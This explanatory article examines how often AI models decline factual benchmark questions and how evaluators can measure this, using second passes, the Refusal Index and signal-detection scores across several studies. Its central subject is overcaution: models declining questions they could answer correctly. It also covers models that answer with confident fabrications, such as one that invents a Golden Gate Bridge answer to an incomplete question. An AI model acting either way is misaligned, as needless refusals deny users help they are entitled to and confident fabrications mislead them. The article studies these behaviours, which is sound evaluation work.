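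Llama's figures give a rough estimate of how many correct answers the extra caution suppressed. With a plain prompt, it got 69.3% of the questions right and 28.8% wrong, and declined 1.9%. Under the prompt that produced the 42.3% decline rate, it declined at most about 70% of the questions it had got wrong, which accounts for 20 points. The questions it had already declined account for up to 2 more. The other 20 points must come from questions it had answered correctly, so it declined nearly three in ten of those.

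Hongshen Xu and colleagues were mainly interested in confident errors, which they call delusions. An instruction to decline when in doubt can't remove errors that the model makes with complete confidence. Under the same prompt, Llama declined 40.3% of the questions it had confidently got wrong and 69.7% of those it had got wrong with less confidence.

### Setting the decline rate from outside the model

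A developer can also train a model to decline, but its decline rate is then hard to adjust. In October 2026, Zhang, Wang and colleagues, in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, examined TruthRL, a training method that gives a model 1 point for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The share of questions that the trained model answered barely changed, even when they retrained it with a different reward for abstaining. They add that this share is still hard to vary through the prompt.

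Moon's training experiment shows that a prompt can change how often a model trained to abstain declines to answer, without giving the evaluator much control over the rate. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B to answer or abstain according to the stated threshold, and at a threshold of 75% it answered 1% of the questions. Adding "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question raised this to more than 93%, although the instruction gave the model no reason to be more confident.

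Zhang and colleagues favour having the model answer every question rather than decide when to decline. A separate method estimates the model's confidence in each answer, and the system withholds answers below a chosen confidence level. Users can raise or lower that level to get any decline rate they want.

The threshold was set so that both approaches answered the same share of questions, because otherwise the more cautious one could look more reliable just by answering fewer. On average across three models and three datasets, the starting model had wrongly answered 84.3% of the questions that TruthRL declined. The figure was 84.6% for the best threshold method in the comparison, which measured confidence by sampling several answers and checking how far their meanings agreed.

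Training a model to abstain did not make it better at choosing which questions to decline. TruthRL made fewer errors at the same answer rate only because its training had also improved its answers. Zhang and colleagues trained models purely for accuracy, then had them decline questions when a confidence estimate based on the model's internal activity fell below a threshold. These models' average error rate was 1.5 points lower than TruthRL's.

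It helps evaluators to collect an answer and a confidence estimate for every question, because they can then calculate the results at any decline rate. OpenAI used such a prompt with SimpleQA in 2024, asking for a best guess and the percentage chance that it was correct. These percentages need checking against the answers, because Moon found that small models often give confidence estimates near 100%. A threshold Moon adjusted on TriviaQA also did worse than declining every question when applied to PopQA at the 75% level.

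### What pressing for answers costs

The most direct drawback of a guess instruction is that it produces more wrong answers, as GPT-5 mini's results on SimpleQA showed. This does no harm on a benchmark meant only to measure recall, but the same instruction would be unsuitable for a medical chatbot. A run with a guess instruction also doesn't show whether the model can distinguish questions it can answer correctly from those it can't.

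Discouraging a model from declining is also risky if some of the questions have no answer. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects more than 35,000 questions that a model ought to decline, drawn from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, such as which country will host the 2050 Olympics. Others contain a false premise, depend on opinion or recent events, or leave out a necessary detail. The main score is recall, the share of these questions that the model declines.

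Of the 20 models, Qwen2.5 32B had the highest average recall, at 71%, and GPT-4o had 69%. Size made little difference. Llama 3.1 averaged 66% with 8 billion parameters and 68% with 405 billion. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning lowered recall. The model s1.1, made by training Qwen2.5 32B in this way, reached only 43%.

Kirichenko and colleagues made some of the questions by deleting the background from a maths problem and leaving only its last sentence. One of these questions was "How many bolts in total does it take?" In its reasoning, s1.1 wrote that it needed more context, but then assumed the question was about the Golden Gate Bridge and answered 1,000,000. A "not enough information" reply would have been correct, and an instruction to guess would have encouraged an answer like the one s1.1 gave.

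Kirichenko and colleagues also tried a long system prompt, which is standing instructions that the model receives before the user's question. It told the model not to guess without sufficient evidence, to question false assumptions and to ask for clarification when a request was unclear. It also said that the model had no internet access and a knowledge cutoff of December 2023. The prompt raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models, but Kirichenko and colleagues doubt that it improves how models reason about uncertainty. Models such as s1.1 often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer.

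The system prompt reportedly did not greatly reduce precision, the share of declines that were justified. But a model with high precision can still lose accuracy on a closed-book benchmark by declining answerable questions. Suppose a model receives 1,000 unanswerable and 1,000 answerable questions, and declines 700 of the first and 70 of the second. Its precision is 91%. On a benchmark containing only the answerable questions, all 70 declines would be unjustified by the same standard, and accuracy could fall by up to 7 points.

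Newer studies find similar trade-offs with multiple-choice questions:

- *Medical questions with the right option removed.* In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs* (2026), models chose one of the wrong options about 70% of the time, even though the prompt allowed them to abstain. A prompt that encouraged caution cut this to 48%. Leaving out Grok 3, accuracy on intact questions fell by only 1 point on average.
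- *A printed "none" option.* In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated* (2026), adding this option made all eleven models give fewer answers to questions whose right answer was missing. It also made ten of them decline more questions that did have a right answer on the list.

There is less evidence about what happens when a prompt presses for answers to unanswerable questions. In Hintsanen's smaller test, GPT-4o-mini answered five of the ten unanswerable questions that came with a demand for a confident answer, and one of the ten that came without it. This is weak evidence because there were so few questions, but the difference is in the expected direction.

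The kind of pressure a prompt applies also affects the decline rate. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tested models by giving them evidence along with a message from a user who insisted on a claim. When the evidence was neutral, the insistence raised the decline rate by 41 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss and 21 points for Qwen3.5. The message asked the model to confirm the claim, and a model that can't do so may reasonably say it can't answer, a difficulty that doesn't arise when the user asks for a guess.

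### Choosing a prompt

Asking the question alone shows a model's default behaviour, which is roughly what a user would see in a chat window. Adding an instruction to guess gives a better measure of recall because it removes most of the effect of caution. Stating a penalty for wrong answers tests how well the model judges when to answer under that rule.

The table compares some prompt wordings. Those with an "I don't know" option come from *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), which used them to test 11 leading models on maths problems.

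| Wording | Used by | What the result mainly reflects |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | Epoch AI until August 2026 | Default behaviour, including caution |
| A guessing game with no penalty; give a "single best guess" | Epoch AI since then | Recall, plus some lucky guesses |
| A best guess with a percentage for confidence | OpenAI, 2024 | Recall, and how well the model judges its own answers |
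| "If you don't know the answer, you can simply output" a set phrase | *Honesty over Accuracy* | Recall and willingness to use the option offered |
| The same, with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for the phrase and −100 for a wrong answer | *Honesty over Accuracy* | Judgement under a rule, if the model responds to the numbers |
| Reply only with an answer or "I abstain" | Moon | In small models, largely the wording itself |

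The guess instruction is the best choice for the main score of a closed-book benchmark, but it has to work on every model. If one model still declines 10% of the questions and the others decline 1%, that model's score may be too low by comparison. Running the benchmark a second time with the bare questions shows how much difference the instruction made.

Asking the question alone better shows how often a chatbot will mislead its users or fail to help them, while a prompt that states a penalty for wrong answers suits someone deciding whether to rely on a model where mistakes are serious. Moon's results are a reason to test more than one penalty prompt, because a high decline rate may be due to the wording around the penalty.

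Whichever prompt the evaluator chooses, a published score should come with:

- the full prompt, including any system prompt and any instruction about length or format, since one line about brevity can change the decline rate by tens of points
- the number of right, wrong and declined questions under each prompt, with a separate score for each
- the method for recognising a decline, because in Moon's tests with the plain rule, more than a third of declines did not appear in the first sentence of the reply
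- for a stated penalty, the results at two or more thresholds, and how often the model answered a question at a strict threshold after declining it at a lenient one, which happened with up to 40% of one model's questions
- the date of any change to the prompt, and which models the evaluator has run again since then

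## How to find out what the model knew when it declined

An evaluator can run the benchmark normally, then ask only the declined questions again and require an answer. Asking for a guess from the start gives a good measure of recall, but it doesn't show which questions the model would otherwise have declined.

### Running a second pass

1. Run the whole benchmark with the ordinary prompt, and grade every reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted.
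2. Collect the questions graded not attempted. Put safety refusals and faulty questions on a separate list.
3. Ask each remaining question again in a new conversation, so that the model doesn't see its earlier reply. Require an answer and remove any option to decline, but otherwise keep the prompt the same.
4. Grade the new answers with the same grader. If the model declines again, count the question as wrong, and note how often this happens.
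5. Report the second-pass results separately before adding them to the first.

The first pass needs a prompt that allows the model to decline. Epoch AI's instruction to guess would leave almost no declined questions to ask again.

In the invented example, model A got 350 of 1,000 questions right and declined 500, while model B got 450 right and declined 20. Suppose that in the second pass model A gets 110 of the 500 questions it declined right, and model B gets 2 of its 20.

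| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Right in the first pass | 350 | 450 |
| Right in the second pass | 110 of 500 | 2 of 20 |
| Accuracy, first pass only | 35.0% | 45.0% |
| Accuracy with every question answered | 46.0% | 45.2% |

Model A now leads model B by 0.8 points. On 1,000 questions, a difference that small could easily be due to chance, so it doesn't establish that model A knows more. But it does show that model B's earlier 10-point lead came from the questions model A declined.

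### The Refusal Index

The second pass also shows how well a model chose which questions to decline. Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, propose measuring this with the Refusal Index. For each question, a model has some probability of declining and some probability of being wrong if it answers. The index is Spearman's rank correlation between the two, which compares how they order the questions. It is 1 if the model is always more likely to decline the questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if declining is unrelated to difficulty.

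Measuring these probabilities directly would take many runs. Two passes give only two facts about each question: whether the model declined it, and whether its answer was wrong once it gave one. For model A, the counts are:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answered in the first pass | 350 | 150 |
| Answered only in the second pass | 110 | 390 |

Pan and colleagues derive a correlation from these counts by assuming that each question has two hidden scores, one for the model's reluctance to answer and one for difficulty. The model declines when reluctance is above one cut-off, and its answer is wrong when difficulty is above another. A Gaussian copula links the scores, so after rescaling they follow a joint normal distribution with correlation ρ. Model A's decline rate of 50% and error rate of 54% fix the cut-offs. The evaluator then chooses the value of ρ that best reproduces the four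 counts and calculates the index as (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2).

For model A, ρ is about 0.69 and the index is about 0.67. Model B's index is about 0.42, but this figure comes from 20 declined questions, and three more right answers among them would lower it to about 0.2.

Pan and colleagues publish a short Python function for the calculation, but they describe its first input as accuracy on attempted questions, while the code requires right answers as a share of all questions. The correct inputs for model A are 0.35, 0.5 and 0.46. Entering its accuracy on attempted questions, 0.70, as the first input would produce an index close to 1.

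#### Judgement and habit

An instruction to be cautious should lower the cut-off for declining but not change the correlation, so the index can separate good judgement from a habit of declining. Model A can answer 46% of the questions correctly. If it declined half of all questions at random, its accuracy would fall to 23%. If it declined only questions it would get wrong, its accuracy would stay at 46%. Its actual accuracy is 35%, about halfway between the two.

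If a stricter prompt made model A decline 70% of the questions and the assumptions held, its accuracy would fall to about 24% and its attempted accuracy would rise to about 81%, but its index would stay at 0.67.

Pan and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA with four prompts that encouraged declining to different degrees. The index varied by an average of 8% of its mean, compared with 29% for accuracy and 19% for attempted accuracy. It also correlated at 0.85 with a measure that takes more computation because it estimates the probability of declining from 100 replies to each question.

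This stability is better evidence for the assumptions than the paper's statistical test of them. Pan and colleagues report that the Gaussian copula fits the counts better than three alternatives. But once the decline rate and error rate are fixed, only one of the four counts is free to vary, and a single correlation can reproduce it exactly. So the counts from one pair of runs can't show whether the assumed distribution is right.

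The index doesn't show how readily a model declines. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of when AI agents should refrain from acting, uses signal detection theory to measure how well an agent judges when to abstain separately from how readily it abstains. The same method works here. Let H be the share of questions the model declined among those it would have answered wrongly, and F the share it declined among those it would have answered correctly. Discrimination is then d′ = z(H) − z(F), and the bias towards answering is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], where z is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

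Model A declined 72% of the questions it would get wrong and 24% of those it would get right, so its discrimination (d′) is 1.30 and its bias towards answering (c) is 0.06, which is almost neutral. Model B has a d′ of 0.78 and a c of 2.23, a very strong bias towards answering. In *AgentAbstain*'s tests, a newer DeepSeek model had almost the same discrimination as its predecessor (1.32 against 1.27) but a stronger bias towards acting (0.76 against 0.49). A change in the decline rate between two versions of a model may therefore reflect only a change in bias.

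#### Results on 16 models

Pan and colleagues calculated the index for 16 models on SimpleQA. These are some of the results:

| Model | Right | Declined | Refusal Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9% | 85% | 0.52 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 2% | 93% | 0.52 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 5% | 74% | 0.49 |
| Qwen3 235B | 38% | 36% | 0.33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 34% | 6% | 0.28 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 8% | 41% | 0.12 |

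The two Claude models had the highest index values, despite getting few questions right. Across the 16 models, accuracy explained only about 24% of the variation in the index. The estimates are imprecise when a model declines almost everything or almost nothing. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the 95% interval runs from 0.41 to 0.63.

*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) also finds that models' knowledge and their judgement of what they know don't always go together, using their confidence instead of their declines. Models whose confidence carried more information about their errors gained more accuracy by answering only the half of the questions they were most confident about. But the accuracy they reached depended mainly on their initial accuracy.

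Pan and colleagues tested five models on the other four datasets. The average index was 0.48 on PreciseWikiQA, a set of closed-book questions generated from Wikipedia. The other three datasets supply a passage. The average was 0.56 when the passage supported a false statement, 0.24 when passages conflicted, and 0.32 when the passage lacked the answer. The last two figures are hard to interpret because those datasets have no right answers, so Pan and colleagues had to add PreciseWikiQA questions to calculate an index.

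The paper also claims that the index ranks models consistently, but the evidence is mixed. Across eight test settings, agreement between the index's rankings was 0.47 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.87 for plain accuracy and 0.90 for the harmonic mean. The index showed higher agreement than the other measures only after a statistical adjustment for accuracy and decline rate. The index is more useful as a supplement to accuracy than as a replacement.

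### Allowing for lucky guesses

Some right answers in a second pass will be lucky guesses, and how many depends heavily on the question format. The table assumes 500 declined questions. The last column is two standard deviations above the number of right answers expected from blind guessing.

| Format | Chance of a lucky answer | Expected right out of 500 | Clearly better than luck |
|---|---|---|---|
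| Yes or no | 50% | 250 | 273 or more |
| Four options | 25% | 125 | 145 or more |
| Five options | 20% | 100 | 118 or more |
| Free answer | Usually close to 0 | Depends on the questions | Depends on the questions |

If the questions had four options each, blind guessing should get slightly more than 110 right, so Model A's 110 right answers would be no evidence of knowledge. Most of them would have to reflect some knowledge if the questions asked for names and exact dates instead.

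Exam designers have long corrected scores for guessing. Frary (1988), in *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, gives the corrected score as R − W/(C − 1), where R is the number of right answers, W the number of wrong ones and C the number of options. With 200 right and 300 wrong on four-option questions, the corrected score is 200 − 100 = 100, so the model would have known about 100 answers and guessed the rest. In Ling and colleagues' study, models got 66% right when pressed on the true-or-false items they had declined. The same correction gives the estimate that they could solve about a third of those items.

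The formula assumes that a test taker either knows the answer or guesses blindly. Frary gives the example of someone who can rule out one wrong option on each of 15 four-option questions. If they guess among the other three, they can expect 5 right and 10 wrong, for a corrected score of 1⅔, although they didn't know any of the answers. A corrected score above zero may therefore come from partial knowledge. People show a similar pattern to models. In several studies, they did better than chance when they went back to questions they had left blank.

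Free answers have no fixed chance baseline. In SimpleQA Verified, 22% of the answers are dates, 20% people, 19% numbers and 15% places. A name is hard to guess, but a year is much easier if the question makes the decade obvious. One way to estimate the baseline is to compare each second-pass answer with the reference answer to a different question of the same type, and count the matches. This accounts for common answers such as "United States", but not for guesses based on clues in the question.

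### When one answer isn't enough

A single forced answer can also miss something the model knows. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, asked three small open models about 1,700 closed-book questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. They took one answer by choosing the most likely next word at each step, then sampled 1,000 more with some randomness. On average, the first answer was right for 21% of questions, but at least one of the 1,000 samples was right for 44%.

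The 44% overestimates what the model knew, because the model could easily get an answer right by luck in 1,000 attempts. Choosing the most frequent answer raised accuracy only to 22%. Gekhman and colleagues therefore trained a simple classifier to judge from a model's internal activity whether an answer was right. They counted a fact as fully known if the classifier scored every right answer above every wrong one. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the reference answer above all the wrong ones even though the model had never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts.

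One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine, and Google's Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 76%. It sometimes answered "Volvo" but never produced the reference answer, "Volvo Buses". The classifier ranked "Volvo Buses" first.

It is debatable whether a benchmark should credit a model with an answer it almost never gives. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, which outside evaluators rarely have for commercial models. The study wasn't specifically about declined questions, so it can't show how much a second pass would miss.

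A more practical approach is to ask each declined question about ten times and record every answer. The evaluator should decide beforehand how to score them, such as by grading the most frequent answer. Giving credit for any right answer among the ten would make the score meaningless for multiple-choice questions, because a model guessing blindly among four options would be right at least once in ten attempts 94% of the time.

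### When the new prompt changes the answers

A second-pass prompt may change more than whether the model declines. Pan and colleagues' second-pass prompt includes ten worked examples, all with answers, whereas up to six of the ten examples in their first-pass prompts were marked as unanswered. Among questions that a model answered under two different prompts, more than 90% received the same grade both times. This is reassuring, but it is weak evidence about questions that the model answered only when forced to.

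As a check, the evaluator can use the second-pass prompt on a sample of the questions model A answered in the first pass. If the model again gets about 70% right, the new wording probably has little effect on its accuracy. The evaluator can also ask the declined questions again with the original prompt, because random variation alone will turn some declines into answers.

With an open model, researchers can also keep the prompt's wording and block the non-committal reply instead. In *Are LLMs Really Not Knowledgeable?*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2024) gave nine models a prompt that told them to say "unsure" if they didn't know. When a model was about to say "unsure", the researchers removed that and other uninformative words from its most likely next words, added the most likely remaining word to the prompt, and let the model continue. On questions about well-known subjects from DBpedia,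 a database based on Wikipedia, this raised Llama 3 70B's accuracy from 11.2% to 23.0%, but Mistral 7B's only from 16.5% to 16.7%.

Tao and colleagues' broader estimate of what models know is less convincing. It counts an answer as known if any of the model's 100 most likely next words or word fragments shares three consecutive characters with the answer. Llama 3 8B scored 90.5% on the same questions by this measure, but with 100 candidates, many of the matches could be coincidences.

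### Was declining a mistake?

If a model declines a question and then answers it correctly when pressed, the first reply seems like a mistake, because the model could have given the user the answer and didn't. On a benchmark scored by plain accuracy, model A lost a point for each of its 110 false abstentions. Traditional exam scoring also favours answering. *To Guess or Not to Guess*, an analysis of exams that deduct marks for wrong answers, shows that answering never gives a test taker a lower expected score than leaving a blank, because the usual deduction only cancels out the gain from blind guessing.

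The opposing view is that a decision should be judged by the information available when it was made. A model that is 20% sure of an answer will be right one time in five, but being right doesn't show that it should have answered. Under Kalai and colleagues' rule, with a one-point penalty for wrong answers, the model should decline.

The first view is appropriate for measuring recall, but the second is fairer for judging the decision to decline. Under the second view, evaluators can test that decision by comparing the model's accuracy on the declined questions with the minimum confidence at which answering improves the expected score under the chosen scoring rule.

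When made to answer the questions it had declined, model A got 22% of them right. Under plain accuracy, it should have answered them. Under the harmonic mean, the break-even point was 23.3%, so declining was slightly better. Under the net score, the break-even point was 50%, so declining was clearly better. Answering all 500 questions would have lowered its net score from +20 to −8.

An average can hide a group of questions that the model should have answered. Suppose the evaluator asks each of model A's 500 declined questions ten times. On 80 of them, the model gives the same answer at least nine times, and that answer is right on 60. On the other 420, its answers vary more, and the most frequent one is right on 50. The total is still 110 correct answers, but accuracy is 75% in the first group and 12% in the second. With a threshold of 50%, model A should have answered the 80 questions and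 was right to decline the rest.

The evaluator should sort the questions by how consistent the answers are, not by whether they are right, because a model could use its own consistency to decide whether to answer but has no access to the answer key. The evaluator still has to check each group's accuracy, because a model can repeat the same wrong guess.

The result also depends on whether the model was told what confidence threshold to apply. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that earlier training methods, which reward right answers and penalise wrong ones, fix a single level of risk tolerance. A model trained this way may decline sensibly by the standard used in training but too often for a particular benchmark. The paper's method trains models to follow a confidence target given in the prompt. With such a model, the evaluator can state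 the threshold before the first pass and use the same figure to judge the declined questions afterwards.

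## How models differ, and which comparisons this distorts

Epoch AI found that the share of SimpleQA Verified questions a model declined ranged from 2% to 82%, depending on the model. Differences this large can change a ranking. They can also distort studies that use closed-book scores for another purpose, such as measuring how much a search engine helps.

### Differences among older models

*FanOutQA* (Zhu, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested seven models on questions that each draw on at least five Wikipedia articles. In the closed-book setting, GPT-4 declined 44% of the questions, compared with 10% for GPT-3.5-turbo and 5% for GPT-4-turbo, often because the models had no access to real-time data. Zhu and colleagues saw this only in the OpenAI models. They counted the refusals as errors, so GPT-4 could earn little credit on nearly half the questions, even if it knew the answers.

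GPT-4-turbo declined about a ninth as often as GPT-4 on the same questions, so the questions alone don't explain how often GPT-4 declined. Declining is still somewhat defensible when the answer can change over time. For example, one question asks which of the five best-selling video games has no physical combat, and the list of best-sellers can change.

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models on 5,000 short questions that a language model had written from Wikipedia pages. It calls every decline a "false refusal", assuming that developers train their models on Wikipedia and that the models have therefore seen the answers. But a model can fail to retain a fact it saw in training, so many of these declines may be honest. Only a second pass would show which were false abstentions.

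The figures are percentages. The last column covers only the questions that the model answered.

| Model | Declined | Right | Wrong when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.1 | 8.7 | 48.4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 63.6 | 17.7 | 51.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 56.8 | 31.6 | 26.8 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 56.7 | 19.0 | 56.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52.0 | 30.1 | 37.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22.9 | 18.5 | 76.0 |
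| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.0 | 39.8 | 50.2 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 19.2 | 25.6 | 68.3 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 15.9 | 18.4 | 78.1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 13.9 | 12.7 | 85.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 7.8 | 17.3 | 81.2 |
| GPT-4o | 4.1 | 52.6 | 45.2 |
| Mistral Nemo | 1.1 | 24.2 | 75.5 |

GPT-4o and Mistral Nemo both answered nearly every question, but GPT-4o got more than twice as many right. By plain accuracy, Mistral Nemo beat Claude 3 Sonnet, 24% to 19%. If Sonnet had answered the questions it declined and got about one in eleven right, it would have caught up. Mistral Nemo declined too few questions to gain much this way.

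Bang and colleagues also asked about things that don't exist, such as an invented animal species, where declining is the right response. GPT-4o described the invented thing as real 42% of the time and Claude 3 Haiku 40%, although Haiku had declined 15 times as many of the questions about real subjects. Haiku's extra caution on real subjects seems to have done little to help it spot false ones. Among other models, the cautious ones did better. Llama 3.1 405B described 7% of the inventions as real, and Mistral 7B 86%.

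Decline rates also varied with the type of answer requested. Bang and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B declined 83% of the time when asked for a single fact from Wikipedia, but 23% of the time when asked for a long answer about a Wikipedia subject. The two tasks used different questions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of answer length.

### Current models on AA-Omniscience

The best current source is AA-Omniscience, a benchmark from Jackson and colleagues at Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and publishes the results. An automated agent writes the questions from authoritative sources in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. It then revises or removes any that are ambiguous or too easy. For example, it changed "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" into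 a question about a Privy Council case decided in 2020.

The models get no passages or tools. Jackson and colleagues explain that the prompt tells the models to answer only if they are confident, because declining is better than answering wrongly. The decline rates therefore partly reflect how each model responds to that instruction, and they are not comparable with Epoch AI's.

In October 2026, the company released version 1.1, which drops questions that had become too easy. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives the new total as 3,000 questions, half the original number, and each model answers each one once.

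The published scores are enough to work out how often a model was right, wrong, or neither. "Neither" covers declined questions and partly correct answers, which are usually few. The last row of the table, Fable 5.2, uses version 1.1 of the questions and the first four rows use the original version, so Fable 5.2's scores are not directly comparable with the others. All figures are approximate percentages.

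| Model | Right | Wrong | Declined or partly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning (2025) | 39 | 49 | 12 |
| Grok 4 (2025) | 39 | 39 | 22 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36 | 31 | 33 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16 | 22 | 62 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum effort (2026) | 79 | 12 | 9 |

According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy and the highest net score. It rarely declines, and its hallucination rate (the share of wrong answers among all replies that weren't right) is about 57%.

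Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon are at the other extreme, with hallucination rates of 4%. Martindale (2026), in *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model*, describes Carbon as the frontier model least likely to hallucinate. This is true by that measure, but Carbon must also have declined, or only partly answered, at least about a third of the questions. The three best net scores, 67, 65 and 64, all belong to versions of Fable 5.2, so Carbon's can't be above 64. Because Carbon gives so few wrong answers, its net score would be higher than that if its accuracy were above about 66%.

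It is unclear whether Carbon can answer fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2. Carbon may have declined only questions it would have got wrong, or it may also have declined many it could have answered correctly, where Fable 5.2 would have given an answer. Plain accuracy counts every declined question as one Carbon couldn't answer.

A model that knows little can still get a low hallucination rate by declining nearly every question that it can't answer correctly, and perhaps many that it could. The small model LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest rate on version 1.1, at 8%. On the earlier version, Artificial Analysis recorded the lowest rate, 1%, for the tiny MiniCPM5-1B.

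Declining to answer also affects the company's overall model ranking, the Intelligence Index. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience makes up 10% of the index, and the hallucination rate, counted in reverse, makes up another 5%. A 40-point fall in the hallucination rate therefore adds 2 points to the index, as much as a 20-point rise in accuracy would add through the accuracy component. Leading models are often only a few points apart, so a change in how readily a model declines could alter their order.

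### Small models on drug questions

Models of similar size can also differ greatly. *LABEL* (Rayeed, Stewart and Ma, 2026) reused the drug questions from *CLADE*, including the "Not enough information to tell" option, to compare what models know about the diseases a drug treats with what they know about the diseases that make it unsafe.

On the 406 safety questions, Granite 3.1 8B chose "not enough information" 67.5% of the time and Qwen2.5-7B 50.7%. OLMo 2 7B chose it about 3% of the time, and the much smaller Qwen2.5-0.5B almost never did. Granite and Qwen2.5-7B chose it far less often on the 450 questions about what a drug treats, at 12.7% and 22.0% respectively.

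Granite got only 12.8% of the safety questions right, less than the 20% expected from blind guessing among the five diseases. OLMo 2 got 33.0%. If Granite had guessed blindly on every question it declined, it would have scored about 26%, closing two-thirds of the gap with OLMo 2 without any additional knowledge.

Declining also affected Rayeed and colleagues' most important comparison. Granite's accuracy was 45.9 points higher on questions about what drugs treat than on questions about when they are unsafe. If it had guessed blindly instead of declining, the difference would be about 35 points. The main finding holds, because OLMo 2 rarely declined the safety questions and still did 23 points worse on them. But when a model declines often, the size of the gap partly reflects which questions it declined.

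### Current models on Arctic science

In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (October 2026), Wilcox, Gao and colleagues reported equally large differences between leading commercial models. They wrote 194 multiple-choice questions from research papers on the Arctic, each with four answers and the option "I abstain from answering". They asked each question in two versions, one with the right answer listed and one with a wrong answer in its place, and repeated both three times. All eight models used high reasoning effort.

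The first two columns give decline rates in per cent. The last gives accuracy when the right answer was on the list, which is derived from the paper's other scores and could be off by about a point.

| Model | Declined, right answer listed | Declined, right answer removed | Right, when listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Astra | 63.0 | 74.1 | 34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 48.5 | 51.0 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 41.3 | 47.5 | 40 |
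| Claude Fable 5.1 | 36.1 | 46.9 | 45 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.4 | 10.3 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 6.0 | 8.6 | 57 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol | 0.2 | 2.1 | 58 |
| ChatGPT 5.6 Terra | 0.0 | 1.5 | 52 |

An evaluator who used the ordinary version of these questions and reported only accuracy would put Sol 24 points ahead of Astra, the newer and generally stronger model. But Astra answered only 37% of the questions and got about nine in ten of those right. It would have matched Sol by also getting about 37% of the questions it declined right, and blind guessing among four answers would get 25% of them right. Astra could therefore know as much as Sol or more.

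Removing the right answer raised the decline rate by only 5 points on average, and the increase was statistically clear only for Astra and Fable 5.1. The decline rate depended much more on the model than on whether the list contained a right answer.

Wilcox and colleagues call a decline a "false abstention" whenever the right answer was on the list. As in *HalluLens*, the label doesn't show that the model knew the answer, because they didn't ask the declined questions again. They also used only one prompt, which explicitly offered the option to abstain, and this may have raised some of the rates. No Arctic specialist checked the questions, so a few declines may have been reasonable because the questions were faulty.

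### What explains the differences

Developers' choices seem to strongly affect how often models decline, but models from the same company can differ widely. Claude models declined much more often than Gemini models in both Epoch AI's test and the Arctic one, which might suggest that caution is typical of Anthropic. The three ChatGPT models, however, had decline rates ranging from 0% to 63% on the same Arctic questions.

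Google's models have changed just as sharply. According to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro had a hallucination rate of 88% on the first version of AA-Omniscience in late 2025, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Gemini 4 models, tested about a year later, had a rate of 4%. The question set changed in between, but dropping easy questions is unlikely to explain a difference of 84 points.

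OpenAI's models changed in the same direction. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose by 4 points. This fits the Arctic results, where Astra declined to answer far more often than Sol.

Newer models don't always decline more, though. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B declined 20% of the *HalluLens* questions, compared with 52% for the earlier Llama 3.1 70B. It answered 32 more questions in every hundred and got about 10 more right. If both models had learned the same facts, about three in ten of the extra answers were right, and the older model had declined a fair number of questions it could have answered correctly. The newer model may also have learned more facts, and the published figures can't separate the two explanations.

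Size only partly explains how often a model declines to answer. Among the *HalluLens* models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the share of questions declined ranged from 8% to 83%. Within the Llama 3.1 family, the smallest model declined most, but the 405-billion-parameter model declined slightly more than the 70-billion one. Large models can also decline very rarely. arrowtsx.dev's *Bigger models are not the way* (2026), a blog post that quotes Artificial Analysis, gives hallucination rates of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, and 28% for GLM-5.2, with 753 billion. The post argues that training on large amounts of factual text teaches a model always to have an answer, but the two models differ in many other ways, so comparing them gives this claim little support. On the Arctic questions, Astra declined often, while Sol hardly ever did.

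General ability is also a poor guide. Jackson and colleagues found that some models with high scores on the Intelligence Index had poor net scores on AA-Omniscience because they guessed too often, while the older Llama 3.1 405B did better than several more capable models.

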